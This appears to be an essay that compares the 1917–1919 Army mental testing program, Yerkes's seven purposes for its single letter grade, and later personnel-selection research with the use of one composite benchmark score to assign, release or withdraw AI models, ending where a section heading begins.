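# Yerkes's seven purposes for mass mental testing and the use of one evaluation score for placement, promotion and discharge

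## The Army tests of 1917 to 1919 and the seven purposes Yerkes gave them

The Army mental testing program was an effort by American psychologists to rate soldiers' intelligence during the First World War. It ran in U.S. Army training camps from the autumn of 1917 until shortly after the war. Examiners gave about 1.7 million men a written or pictorial test lasting about an hour or less. They converted each man's score to a letter from A to E and passed it to the officers who decided what to do with him. Robert Yerkes, the psychologist in charge, gave the rating seven purposes, including building companies of suitable strength, choosing candidates for officer training and finding men to discharge.

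These are different decisions, and mistakes in them have different consequences. Developers and users of AI systems make similar decisions. They put a model through many tests, often combine the results into one number, and then decide what work to give the model, how widely to release it and whether to withdraw it. The Army's program is an early and very large case of one rating being used for all of these decisions at once.

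### Yerkes and the growth of the program

Robert Mearns Yerkes (1876–1956) studied animals before he turned to military testing. Hilgard (1965), in *Robert Mearns Yerkes*, describes him as best known for his research on animal behavior, especially that of the higher primates. When the United States declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917, Yerkes was president of the American Psychological Association, and he used the office to organize the country's psychologists for war work. He also chaired the Psychology Committee of the National Research Council, which put scientists at the government's service. According to the magazine Behavioral Scientist, he proposed group intelligence testing to the Army through the council.

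A smaller committee of seven, also chaired by Yerkes, prepared the tests. Its members included Lewis Terman, who had produced the standard American version of the Binet intelligence scale, and Henry Goddard, who had studied children with intellectual disabilities at a school in Vineland, New Jersey. The committee devised and tried out its methods from June to August 1917. In August the Surgeon General, the head of the Army's Medical Department, accepted the methods for an official trial, and the Army made Yerkes a major in the Sanitary Corps.

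Yerkes (1918) reports in *Measuring the Mental Strength of an Army* that forty psychologists examined nearly 100,000 men in four camps between October 1 and December 1, 1917. The men examined included officers and students in officers' training camps as well as drafted men. A medical officer inspected the work in December and reported favorably. On January 19, 1918, the Secretary of War approved a plan to extend testing to the whole Army, with a new Division of Psychology in the Surgeon General's office to run it.

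The examiners then revised the tests, and the new versions came into use on April 27, 1918. By then they had examined about 140,000 soldiers with the older methods. The total reached 600,000 by July 1. Yerkes (1919), in *Report of the Psychology Committee of the National Research Council*, put the final figure at 1,726,000 men in thirty-five camps by January 1, 1919, about 41,000 of them commissioned officers. In one month the camps gave nearly 300,000 examinations. A camp's staff of four officers, six trained enlisted men and thirty to forty privates working as clerks and scorers could examine 1,000 to 2,000 recruits a day.

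To test so many men quickly, the Army trained new examiners in a two-month course at Fort Oglethorpe, Georgia. Yerkes wrote that about 100 officers and 300 enlisted men took the course. The historical article *From the US Military to American Prisons* gives lower figures of 68 officers and 226 enlisted men. These few hundred examiners rated well over a million soldiers.

### Alpha, Beta and the individual examinations

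The Army used two group tests and a set of individual ones. Carl Brigham, who had worked on the tests during the war, describes all of them in *A Study of American Intelligence* (1923). He went on to use the scores to build an argument about race and immigration, but his account of the tests' content does not depend on that argument.

Alpha was the group test for men who could read English. It had eight parts:

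- following oral directions
- arithmetical reasoning
- practical judgment
- telling synonyms from antonyms
- disarranged sentences
- completing number series
- analogies
- general information

Between 100 and 200 men usually sat the test together, and some rooms held 500. The test took forty to fifty minutes. Men answered by underlining, crossing out or ticking, and clerks marked the papers with stencils, so no marker had to judge whether an answer was good. The questions in each part ran from easy to hard. Nearly every man could make a start, and even the most able men could hardly finish in the time. The examiners used five parallel forms to make coaching difficult.

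The committee had set a dozen requirements for the test, including that it be as independent of schooling as possible. Alpha cannot have met that requirement very well, since two of its eight parts tested vocabulary and general information.

Beta was the group test for men who could not read English and for men who had done badly on Alpha. This was a large share of the draft. Of the 1.56 million men for whom the Army had figures, nearly 30 percent could not read a newspaper and write a letter home. The examiner explained the test in pantomime while a demonstrator worked sample problems on a blackboard. The seven parts, each two or three minutes long, were:

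- tracing a path through a maze
- counting the cubes in a drawing of a pile
- continuing a pattern of Xs and Os
- matching symbols to digits
- checking whether two numbers were the same
- drawing in the missing part of a picture
- working out how cut pieces fit together to make a figure

Beta could be taken without English, but it still required familiarity with the objects pictured. In the picture test, men had to supply missing parts, including the mouth on a face, the strings of a violin and the net on a tennis court. Anyone could supply the mouth, but a farm laborer might miss the strings and the net without being slow.

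Examiners tested men who failed Beta one-on-one. Those who spoke English took the Stanford-Binet scale or the Yerkes-Bridges point scale. The Stanford-Binet gives its result as a mental age, the age at which an ordinary child does equally well. Men who did not speak English took a performance scale of construction puzzles and similar tasks, which the examiner explained by gesture.

A man with a low Alpha score went on to Beta, and a man with a low Beta score was supposed to get an individual examination, so that neither poor English nor one bad performance on a group test would settle his grade. The camps could not always follow this order. Brigham admitted that in the rush examiners did not call back every man who should have had an individual examination. Some men also kept an Alpha grade when they should have had a Beta grade, or the reverse, though he thought that most received a proper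 grade. The examiners gave more than 83,000 individual examinations, about one for every twenty enlisted men.

Brigham regarded the group method as the committee's real achievement. The individual scales already existed, and before the war many psychologists would have laughed at the idea of examining two or three hundred men at a time.

### From a score to a letter

An Alpha score ranged from 0 to 212 and was the sum of the points a man earned on the test's eight parts. A Beta score ranged from 0 to 118. Each was a composite rating, one number or grade made by combining results on several tests. Two men who scored 100 on Alpha had the same composite rating even if one had earned most of his points in arithmetic and the other in vocabulary.

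The examiners used the bands below to convert the points into letters, which officers worked with instead. Clarence Yoakum and Yerkes published these bands in their 1920 handbook *Army Mental Tests*. The last column distinguishes commissioned officers (lieutenants and above), non-commissioned officers (corporals and sergeants) and privates.

| Grade | Intelligence | Alpha score | Beta score | Share of men | Type of soldier |
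|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Very superior | 135–212 | 100–118 | 4–5% | High officer type, if he also has leadership and other necessary qualities |
| B | Superior | 105–134 | 90–99 | 8–10% | Many suited to a commission; much non-commissioned officer material |
| C+ | High average | 75–104 | 80–89 | 15–18% | Much non-commissioned officer material; now and then a man fit for a commission through his power to command |
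| C | Average | 45–74 | 65–79 | About 25% | Excellent privates; some fair non-commissioned officer material |
| C− | Low average | 25–44 | 45–64 | About 20% | Usually good privates, satisfactory at routine work |
| D | Inferior | 15–24 | 20–44 | About 15% | Fair soldiers, slow to learn and short on initiative; rarely rise above private |
| D− | Very inferior | 0–14 | 0–19 | The rest, together with E | Fit for regular service |
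| E | Very inferior | 0–14 | 0–19 | The rest, together with D− | Development battalion, special service unit, rejection or discharge |

A cut-off is the score at which a decision changes. If a camp sent only A men to officer training, the cut-off on Alpha would be 135, and a man who scored 134 would not go. His letter grade would not show how close he came. Men with the same letter could also have quite different scores, especially in the wider bands. On Alpha the A band is 78 points wide and the D band only 10, while on Beta the D band is the widest, at 25 points.

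The bottom two rows, D− and E, have the same score bands. Among men with these scores, examiners gave a D− to those they judged fit for regular service and an E to those they judged unfit for it, so an E reflects the examiner's recommendation as much as the man's score. An officer who treated the E as independent evidence for discharging a man would have been counting the examiner's opinion twice.

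In their handbook's table, Yoakum and Yerkes treated a man with grade A, the top grade, as officer material only if he also had leadership and other qualities. Neither Alpha nor Beta measured leadership, so an officer using the table had to get part of the evidence elsewhere.

### How the purposes multiplied

The program began as a medical screen. In their first plan, submitted to the Surgeon General in 1917, the psychologists offered to examine recruits for four kinds of defect: "intellectual deficiency, psychopathic tendencies, nervous instability, and inadequate self-control". In keeping with this aim, the examiners at first worked in the wards of base hospitals and reported through the Medical Department. Yerkes recalled that they had expected their main service to be finding mentally deficient men and advising on what to do with them.

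Line officers, who commanded troops, wanted more than this, and by Yerkes's account their wishes were clear long before the trial ended. The medical inspector who reviewed the work listed three chief purposes for testing: to help separate out the mentally incompetent, to classify men by mental capacity, and to help select competent men for responsible positions. In his 1918 paper, Yerkes named the same three as benefits, along with balancing units in mental strength.

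The rating had begun as a medical finding, but by the summer of 1918 examiners sent it at once to the camp's personnel officer, who made assignments. The examiners usually worked in a building in the depot brigade, where drafted men first reported. Only men who seemed deficient, or who appeared to need a psychiatric examination, went on to a psychiatrist.

In another respect, the purposes narrowed toward what the tests could score. Most of the 1917 sentence is about temperament: instability, self-control and psychopathic tendencies. None of the fifteen parts of Alpha and Beta was meant to measure temperament. The lists Yerkes published after the war deal almost entirely with intelligence and say little about temperament beyond a phrase about "mental peculiarities" in one list and an item on troublesome men in another.

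Yoakum and Yerkes gave a slightly different account of the beginning in their 1920 handbook. They wrote that the committee had hoped from the start to pick out exceptional men for special tasks, and that it had required the test to be hard enough to measure high intelligence. That may be true, but the psychologists did not mention this hope in the sentence they put to the Surgeon General in 1917, and Yoakum and Yerkes were writing after officers had begun using the ratings for promotion.

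### The seven purposes

The list now known as Yerkes's seven purposes comes from the same 1920 handbook, so Yoakum shares the authorship. The seven can be sorted by the inspector's three purposes: classifying men by capacity, which means assigning them to a job or unit; selecting men for responsible positions, which means promotion; and separating out the incompetent, which means removal. The table gives the seven in plain words, each with the closest matching decision about an AI model.

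| Purpose in the 1920 handbook | Kind of decision | Matching decision about an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Grade men by mental ability, to supplement records of their occupations and aid assignment | Assignment | Which tasks to give the model |
| Rate each man so that personnel officers can build units of equal or suitable strength | Assignment | Which models to combine in a team |
| Examine and report on men who respond badly to training or cause trouble | Removal | Whether to restrict a model after complaints or failures in use |
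| Help development battalions to grade, train and finally place their men | Assignment | What further training and trial work to give a doubtful model |
| Find men of superior ability for officer training, promotion or special tasks | Promotion | Whether to release a model more widely or give it more permissions |
| Find and place men of marked special skill, such as scouts and observers | Assignment | Whether to give a specialized model the work it is best at |
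| Find men whose low ability calls for discharge, a development battalion, a labor unit or ordinary training | Removal | Whether to withdraw a model or confine it to simple work |

Some of these fit their category loosely. In a development battalion, officers observed men of doubtful fitness and gave them preliminary training to learn whether the Army could use them. A man could leave for regular duty or for home, so the decision to send him there fell between assignment and removal. Examining a troublesome man could also end without his removal, and the final purpose includes "regular military training" among its possible outcomes. Examiners recommended discharge for only about one man in two hundred.

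The seven purposes also differ in how much they rely on the rating. The first uses it to supplement what the Army already knew about a man's trade. The item on troublesome men calls for a careful examination of someone whose officers have already seen him fail, and a letter grade from his first weeks in camp could be only a small part of that. Neither group test covered scouting or field observation, so a high grade might suggest that a man would learn the work of a scout or observer quickly, but it could not show that he already had the skill.

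### Other lists from the same years

Yerkes and his colleagues drew up such lists more than once, and the versions do not agree. The earliest of the postwar lists appeared in January 1919 in a paper for mining and metallurgical engineers. The abstract of Yerkes (1919), in *Mental Tests In Industry*, sets out these specific purposes:

1. discovering men of superior intelligence for advancement
2. sending men of very low ability to development battalions
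3. forming units of uniform mental strength where the Army wanted uniformity
4. forming units of superior strength where the work demanded it
5. selecting men for particular duties or for training in colleges and technical schools
6. forming training groups early, so that each man received instruction suited to him

The abstract breaks off at a semicolon after the sixth purpose. The missing seventh was very likely discharge, judging by the handbook of 1920. Besides the seven purposes, the handbook contains a second list of seven, headed as results actually achieved. This list includes all six of the abstract's items, with the two on units merged into one. Its first item is the assignment of a rating to every soldier, and its last is the elimination of men too low in intelligence for any military service.

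In March 1919 Yerkes published another list of seven purposes in his report to the National Research Council. He called them "principal practical uses" and said that they were common to most of the camps where testing took place. This list gives more space than the 1920 list to men at the top and bottom of the scale. Two items concern able men: finding those who deserve promotion or unusual responsibility, and choosing candidates for officers' and non-commissioned officers' schools. Three items concern men at the bottom, with separate entries for development battalions, labor battalions and discharge, which the 1920 list combines in one entry. The other two uses are building units and forming training groups by ability.

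The March list does not mention troublesome men, or scouts and other men of special skill, and the 1920 purposes do not include training groups. This may be partly because the 1920 purposes describe what the service was meant to do for the Army, while the March list describes what most camps did with the ratings. If so, few camps may have relied on ratings for troublesome men or scouts. This is a guess, since Yerkes did not give figures by camp.

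The number seven was not fixed, but all four lists include advancing able men, composing units, and sending the least able to development battalions. Even these shared uses could conflict. To give every company in a regiment the same mental strength, a personnel officer had to spread the men rated A and B evenly. To form a superior unit for difficult work, he had to take them from the other companies. He could use the ratings to identify these men, but not to choose between the two policies.

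### What would count as evidence for a purpose

Whether a rating serves a purpose depends on what the men go on to do. The later performance or outcome that a score is supposed to predict is called a criterion. For an officer candidate, the criterion might be whether he completed the training camp, and for a coding model, whether its changes to a program still work a month later. Brigham compared Alpha scores with success in officers' training camps, and separately compared Army test records with success in civil occupations.

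Each of the seven purposes needs its own criterion. For balancing companies, it would be something like how evenly the companies of a regiment progressed in training. For discharge, it would be how low-scoring men performed when the Army kept them. Yerkes came close to naming a criterion for discharge when he wrote that few men with a mental age under ten were likely to have been worth the cost of maintaining, equipping and training them, but he gave no record of how such men had served.

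Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation or use of a score. It is a property of that interpretation or use rather than of the test itself. Evidence that men with high Alpha scores did better in officer training would support using Alpha to choose officer candidates, but it would not show whether a man with a low score could look after horses.

The committee of 1917 used "validity" in a narrower sense. It wanted "a high degree of validity as a measure of intelligence", and it started with thirteen candidate tests, which the psychologists present rated on that quality. They then tried the tests on selected groups and dropped any test that fell short. The comparison groups included men in institutions for the "feeble-minded", the term then used for people with intellectual disabilities. That comparison is directly relevant to the purpose the psychologists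 first offered the Surgeon General, detecting intellectual deficiency. It is much weaker evidence that the tests could help choose a sergeant, and hardly any evidence that they could help balance two companies or find a scout.

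## The case for one rating that serves every decision

The Army had only months to prepare its recruits for France, and it would have needed seven research programs if each purpose required its own criterion. A defender of the single rating can argue that a man who learns quickly and reasons well will probably do better at most of what the Army might ask of him, so one good measure of that ability would inform every decision. Anyone who ranks AI models by one number can make the same argument.

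Using one rating also saves money and time. Yerkes reported that by the end of June 1918 the Army had prepared materials for examining 1.5 million soldiers. A separate test for each purpose would have multiplied the printing, the training of examiners and the hours recruits spent away from drill. Yerkes wanted each camp to have one psychological center where officers could bring problems of assignment, training, discipline and morale, and a single grade gave them all the same starting point. Testing an AI model also takes money and staff time, and a developer can often calculate a composite rating from results it already has.

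A single rating also let a personnel officer, in principle, read a B from a camp in Georgia just as he read a B from a camp in Kansas. According to Warne, Burton and colleagues (2019), in *Stephen Jay Gould’s Analysis of the Army Beta Test*, the psychologists first tried Beta with longer time limits, but literate men who took both tests then did better on Beta than on Alpha. The psychologists cut the limits, partly to bring the two sets of scores into line. The scores were still not fully comparable, because camps defined literacy differently and a man who took Alpha in one camp might have taken Beta in another. Warne and colleagues defend the test but still call some comparisons across camps "shaky at best".

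A single rating is also hard for a local commander to manipulate. A captain could praise a favorite, but he could not change the score that clerks counted with stencils. He could still ignore the grade, and some officers did. With AI models, a product team might pick whichever test makes its own model look best. A company can prevent this by fixing its composite rating in advance.

These advantages matter only if the rating bears on the decisions, since a man's height is also easy to measure, comparable across camps and hard to manipulate. The case for one rating therefore depends on whether a general ability exists and whether it matters for most of the work.

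### Officers' judgments of military value

The Army's psychologists checked their ratings against the opinions of officers who knew the men and reported some of the results as correlations. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that shows how closely two measures rise and fall together, with 0 meaning no such relation. Its square is the share of the variance, or spread, in one measure that the other accounts for.

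In their 1920 handbook, Yoakum and Yerkes put the correlation between Alpha scores and officers' ratings of their men at 0.50 to 0.70. Alpha scores therefore accounted for between a quarter and a half of the variance in those ratings.

The handbook also describes two comparisons of test results with officers' judgments in particular camps. In one, officers sorted 965 men, whom they had known for six to twelve months, into the best, the average and the poorest. The men took the test afterward, so the scores could not have influenced the officers. The best group scored about twice as high on average as the poorest. In the other, company commanders rated 765 regular soldiers from 1 to 5 for their practical value as soldiers. The psychological rating matched the commander's exactly for about half the men and was within one step for nearly nine in ten.

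Ratings can often agree within one step by chance. If commanders and examiners had each independently placed 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10 percent of the men in the five classes, they would have agreed exactly on about a quarter of the men and within one step on about two-thirds. The Army's figures are well above that, so the ratings did contain information about how useful officers found their men.

Men who scored well on one Army test also tended to score well on the others. Beta scores correlated at 0.811 with Alpha and at 0.727 with the individual Stanford-Binet scale, according to figures Warne and colleagues took from the Army's official 1921 report. Scores on the seven parts of Beta all correlated positively with one another, and Warne and colleagues found that a model with one general ability fitted those correlations. These results suggest that the tests ranked men on much the same quality,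 but they do not show that this quality was useful to the Army, so the officers' ratings matter more.

Beta scores correlated positively with commanding officers' ratings of job performance and with military rank. Rank is a poor criterion, because officers could see the scores and a low score sometimes kept a man from promotion. Part of the correlation with rank may therefore come from the Army's use of the test.

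Many commanders were satisfied with the testing. The commander of Camp Hancock, Georgia, collected the opinions of fourteen officers, and only one was unfavorable. That officer complained that men at the back of a crowded room could not hear the instructions. The approval of the other thirteen is some evidence in the ratings' favor, since none of them had tested the men, but it does not show which of their decisions the ratings improved.

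An officer's overall opinion of a soldier is also a composite rating, since it mixes quickness with obedience, fitness and perhaps likability. In the Army's best evidence, the test's overall grade agreed fairly well with the officer's. This supports the idea that some soldiers were generally useful and that the test could partly identify them.

### General ability across civilian jobs

Yerkes hoped that the Army's methods would continue in peacetime. *Psychologists and the War* (2017) quotes his wish that civil institutions would take over the war's lesson in "human engineering". Trabue and Stockbridge (1920) moved quickly to meet the demand with *The Mentimeter and How to Use It*, a popular account of intelligence measurement built around their own set of tests.

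In early civilian use, a test might predict performance well in one factory and badly in the next, and for decades many personnel psychologists concluded that each workplace had to check its own tests. From the late 1970s Frank Schmidt and John Hunter argued that much of this variation came from small samples rather than real differences between workplaces. If the true correlation between test scores and performance is 0.3 and each employer studies 70 workers, chance alone will produce results from about 0.1 to 0.5.

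Their method, validity generalization, pools many such studies. The researcher averages the correlations and works out how much they would vary by chance. If little variation remains beyond that, the test probably works about equally well in all the settings. The researcher then corrects the average for two problems that tend to lower it. Supervisors rate performance inconsistently, and the workers studied vary less in ability than the applicants did, because employers have usually turned away the weak ones.

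Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, put the corrected correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51. This is the strongest evidence from human work for a single rating. But the correlation varied with the type of work, from 0.58 for professional and managerial jobs to 0.23 for completely unskilled ones. The lower figure is more relevant to the Army service units that mainly did manual labor, though Warne and colleagues report that only about 0.6 percent of the men the Army tested went to them.

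Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, estimated the validity of ability tests at 0.31. They objected mainly to how earlier researchers had corrected for applicants whom employers had turned away. Those researchers had applied the correction broadly, even to studies of existing employees who had not been selected using the test being studied. The range of ability in such studies may have narrowed very little, so a large correction inflates the result. In the revised figures, structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same job-related questions, had a validity of 0.42 and so predicted performance better than ability tests.

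A correlation of 0.51 accounts for about 26 percent of the variance in job performance, and one of 0.31 for about 10 percent. Even at the lower figure, general ability helps to predict performance in many kinds of work, but an employer who relied on it alone would miss most of what separates good workers from poor ones. Most of these studies also measured performance by supervisors' ratings of people already in the job. A test can predict those ratings and still be little help in deciding who should work together or whom to dismiss.

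### How the one-factor model works

"General ability" has a precise statistical meaning, which is the same for soldiers and AI models. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He explained this by a general factor, a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation that tests share. Researchers can't observe this factor directly, so they infer it from the correlations in the following way.

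1. Put every test on the same scale by subtracting the average score and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how far scores typically lie from the average. Each test now has an average of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. Calculate the correlation between every pair of tests.
3. Assume that each score is the sum of two parts: *score = loading × factor + remainder*. The factor is the test-taker's general level. The loading is a number, one for each test, that shows how strongly the test depends on that level. The remainder covers specific skill and luck.
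4. Choose the loadings that best reproduce the correlations. If the remainders are unrelated, two tests should correlate at the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 imply a correlation of 0.72.
5. Square each loading to get the share of that test's variance that the factor explains. A loading of 0.9 gives 81 percent. The average over all the tests is the share for the whole set.
6. Check whether one factor is enough. A common method is parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it explains more variance than a factor from random numbers in a table of the same size would.

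Two models with the same general level can still differ substantially on a test, even when the general factor explains 75 percent of the variance in scores. If scores are scaled to a variance of 1, the part the factor doesn't explain has a variance of 0.25. When two models tie on the factor, the gap between their scores is the difference between their unexplained parts, which has a variance of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The square root of 0.5 is about 0.71, so the two models will typically differ by about 0.7 standard deviations on the test. If the standard deviation is 15 percentage points, that is a gap of about 11 points.

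By the same calculation, two models picked at random typically differ by about 1.4 standard deviations. If they tie on the factor, the expected gap is half as large, which is still substantial. If the remainders are normally distributed, about one tied pair in six will differ by more than one standard deviation, and a model that leads by one standard deviation on the factor will still score lower on this test about one time in nine.

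Some of these gaps are noise that would change on a retest, so not all of the 0.7 is a lasting difference in skill. A user who needs the specific skill cannot tell from the general rating how much of it is lasting.

### One factor in AI benchmarks

AI researchers test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, which makes the one-factor model appealing.

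In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) applied factor analysis to scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis for 156 language models on ten benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported one factor, which explained 75 percent of the total variance. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76, so each shared more than half its variance with the factor. This is better evidence for ranking models by one number than the Army had for its single rating.

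Haznitrama and colleagues argued that many standard benchmarks measure the same thing, and they saw this as a limitation of current evaluation. They gave ten models three tests adapted from neuropsychology. The models' overall results correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks, as one would expect if models have a general ability. But scores on one of the tests, a set of visual puzzles in which the model picks the missing piece of a pattern, correlated at only 0.09 with that average. This last figure is very uncertain because the study included only ten models.

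The same model could also score very differently when only the format of a task changed. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored 0.631 on a search task when given only images and 0.989 when the researchers added text containing the same information. A user with image-only work would want to know about this gap but could not learn of it from the model's position on a general factor.

*One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) put the one-factor model to a harder test, using twelve benchmarks from a July 6, 2026 snapshot of the Artificial Analysis rankings. Four were "economic" benchmarks, meant to stand in for paid professional work or for long tasks that require software tools. The complete data covered 96 model configurations, counting one model run at two levels of reasoning effort as two. The first principal component, the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance, accounted for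 79.4 percent of the total.

That figure is close to the 75 percent in the earlier study, but both studies use data from the same company, so they are not independent confirmations. Their methods also differ slightly, since a principal component includes variance specific to single tests, while a factor model is meant to isolate what the tests share.

Zhu set four hypotheses and their thresholds before the analysis. The two parts of the second hypothesis had different outcomes. For some tests, he extracted three factors to see how much the first dominated, although parallel analysis supported only one factor.

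| Hypothesis | Threshold set in advance | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One factor dominates | First factor has over 50% of the variance the tests share | 74.5% | Supported |
| 2a. The dominant factor tracks release date | Date accounts for at least 30% of the variance in factor scores, more than for any other factor | 50.5% | Supported |
| 2b. Removing the effect of date shrinks the factor | Its share falls by at least 15 points | It fell by 14.9 points, to 59.6% | Not met |
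| 3. Economic benchmarks form their own factor | Parallel analysis keeps such a factor after adjustment for date | It kept only one general factor | Not supported |
| 4. Several factors predict economic scores better than one index | Clear overall gain, and a gain on most of the four benchmarks | Small overall gain, clear on three of the four | Supported, with some prediction methods |

The third and fourth results conflict. By the structural test, the economic benchmarks are not distinct from the others, so a separate rating for economic work looks unnecessary. In the more practical predictive test, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the eleven explained 77 percent of the variance in the economic scores, and three factors raised this to about 81 percent.

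The gain was small. It appeared with linear prediction methods, which fitted the data best, but reversed with methods based on decision trees. Several factors also predicted the other eight benchmarks better on average than the single index did, so the index missed something more general than skill at paid work. Because three economic benchmarks were always among the eleven predictors, the test does not show whether academic benchmarks alone would have been enough.

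The 77 percent figure gives real support to the case for one rating. One number provides most of what is needed for a rough ranking of models on tasks like these. The structural result is weaker support than it seems, because 96 configurations are few for detecting a second factor. Parallel analysis would have kept the second component only if it had been about 1.7 times its actual size.

Other studies disagree about how many factors there are. Zhu cites one that found three factors among 29 models and another that found eight among 60. The two studies used different benchmarks and rules for keeping a factor. The general factor appears repeatedly, but the evidence that no other factor matters is much weaker.

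### One number for each AI system

The research organization Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index and updates it continuously. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains the method behind it. The researchers wanted to compare models that had never been tested on the same benchmarks, and to track progress over years in which new models kept reaching the top of old ones.

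They gave each model one number for its capability, *C*, and each benchmark one number for its difficulty, *D*. A third number, *α*, describes how quickly scores on a benchmark rise with capability. The predicted score is

*score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))*

This is an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The curve flattens near 0 percent when capability is far below difficulty, and near 100 percent when it is far above.

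The researchers collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They then adjusted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by computer until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. Since the scale has no natural zero, they set the difficulty of an older benchmark, WinoGrande, at 0 and its slope at 1. On this scale, GPT-4, from March 2023, has a capability of 1.60 and high-effort GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65.

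Suppose a new benchmark has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2. The formula predicts about 31 percent for GPT-4 and 79 percent for GPT-5, even if neither has been tested on it. The method can therefore compare models from different years, provided enough other models connect them through shared benchmarks.

Ho and colleagues also compared the capability number with a measure that was not used to calculate it, the length of software tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a human would need. The number accounted for 85 percent of the variance in task length on a logarithmic scale, compared with a median of 62 percent for the individual benchmarks that had enough data for the same comparison. One benchmark, FrontierMath, reached 97 percent, but on only about ten models. Combining many tests seems to cancel some of the quirks of each, which is a good argument for a composite rating.

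Ho and colleagues nevertheless say plainly that the single number is a simplification. Anthropic's Claude models did better than that number predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse on GeoBench, which requires understanding images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. The researchers also cite an analysis of essentially the same data in which a second component distinguished models that were strong in coding but weak in vision and mathematics.

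The number also omits speed and price, which may decide whether a company can use a model. It inherits the benchmarks' faults, which include unrealistic tasks, errors in the answers, and probably too much weight on mathematics and reasoning. It also depends on how benchmark builders divide up their questions, since splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would give its questions about twice the weight.

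### Size, release date and the spread of models

A general factor shows that scores rise and fall together, but not why. Among soldiers, one likely reason was schooling. Warne and colleagues report median correlations with years of education of 0.65 for Alpha scores and 0.55 for Beta scores. Among AI models, the corresponding possible reasons are size and release date.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) examined 4,395 models on 19 reasoning and language tasks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models that anyone can download. In an ordinary factor model, one dominant factor accounted for 72 percent of the variance the tasks shared. A model's parameter count, the usual measure of its size, accounted for about 47 percent of that factor's variance. Kearns concluded that the factor was largely a proxy for size and that it was a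 mistake to treat it as a general ability.

His figures support a milder conclusion, that model size explains part of the common pattern but leaves a good deal unexplained. When he adjusted the scores to fit an S-shaped curve and added size to the analysis, two large factors, with 41 and 36 percent, replaced the dominant one. But almost the same split appeared when he adjusted the scores and left size out, so the change in scale seems to explain most of the difference. After he removed the effect of size from each task separately, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48.

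A factor that tracks model size can also be a real ability. Larger models are generally better at many tasks, just as men with more schooling could often read orders more easily. But the factor is less useful for choosing between models of the same size, because part of its apparent power came from differences in size.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, studied more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard, using their answers to individual questions. The best-supported structure combined a general factor with a separate factor for each benchmark. The link between model size and the general factor was very stable, which suggests that the factor is more than an accident of one analysis. But improvement with size on one benchmark sometimes went with worse performance on another. About 9 percent of the variance in scores was associated with who submitted the model,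 which also reflects differences in training and documentation.

The large samples in these studies are also less informative than they appear. Hardy and colleagues point out that many of the models were modified copies of a few originals. A thousand downloadable models may include hundreds that are closely related, so they may provide less independent evidence than a thousand soldiers would.

Release date matters more for the leading models, whose developers rarely publish their size. In Zhu's data, timing and scale alone explained about 46 percent of the variance in the economic scores. Adjusting for date cut the general factor's share from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, but the uncertainty range ran from a small increase to a fall of nearly 33 points. When he kept only one configuration of each model, the fall was 24.1 points. Some of what looks like general ability is probably the whole field's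 progress from year to year.

A buyer usually chooses among a few recent models, which score close together on the factor. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues put the ten best within about 0.2 units of each other, about a sixth of the distance between Claude 2.0, from 2023, and GPT-5.

Such a narrow range reduces the share of the variance that the factor explains. In the earlier test, that share was 75 percent. If the models on a shortlist are only half as spread out on the factor, its part of the variance falls from 0.75 to about 0.19 while the remainder stays at 0.25, so the factor explains about 43 percent. If the models are a third as spread out, it explains 25 percent. These figures assume that specific skills vary as much among leading models as among all models, which may not be true.

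None of these researchers fitted the factor only to leading models released within a few months of each other. Zhu came closest by adjusting for date, and the factor was still by far the largest. A single rating is therefore probably still useful for comparing leading models, but likely less useful than the figures of 75 and 79 percent suggest. It works best when the differences are large, as when a company compares this year's model with one from three years ago.

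### Safety behavior outside the general factor

A factor can summarize only the tests that went into it. Apart from the four economic benchmarks, Zhu's set covered academic knowledge, scientific coding, finding information in long documents and following instructions. One score penalized false answers, which bears on whether a user can trust a model, but Zhu's categories do not include deception, staying within granted permissions or refusing to help with an attack. Haznitrama and colleagues chose their ten benchmarks as standard measures of intelligence and practical capability. Kearns states that his tasks do not assess safety or alignment, meaning how well a system's behavior fits what its users intend.

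The missing tests weaken the claim that one ability underlies most decisions. A more capable model might behave more safely because it may understand instructions better, or less safely because it may find more ways around a restriction. To find out, a researcher would have to measure general capability and safe behavior in the same models, which these factor analyses did not do.

Adding a few safety tests to the composite would not be enough to make it serve every decision either. Alpha and Epoch's index both follow a compensatory rule, in which strength on one measure can offset weakness on another. If a developer averaged eleven capability benchmarks with one test of whether a model stays within its permissions, a model could fail that test completely and lose only a twelfth of the possible score.

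## The case for separate evidence for each decision

A developer could give the permissions test more weight in the average, but the right weight depends on the decision. Staying within permissions matters little for a model that summarizes documents on an isolated computer, and a great deal for one that can send payments. Psychologists who studied personnel testing concluded more generally from problems like this that evidence can support a score only for a stated interpretation and use.

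*The Origins and Consequences of Mental Testing in the U.S. Military* (Robinson, 2025) describes military testing as the first program to move explicitly from specialized tests for specific purposes to a test of general ability. The Army could then use the test in situations that its designers had not considered. Supporters of separate evidence accept that the test can work in such situations, but they want someone to check it for each new use.

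### Selection, placement and classification

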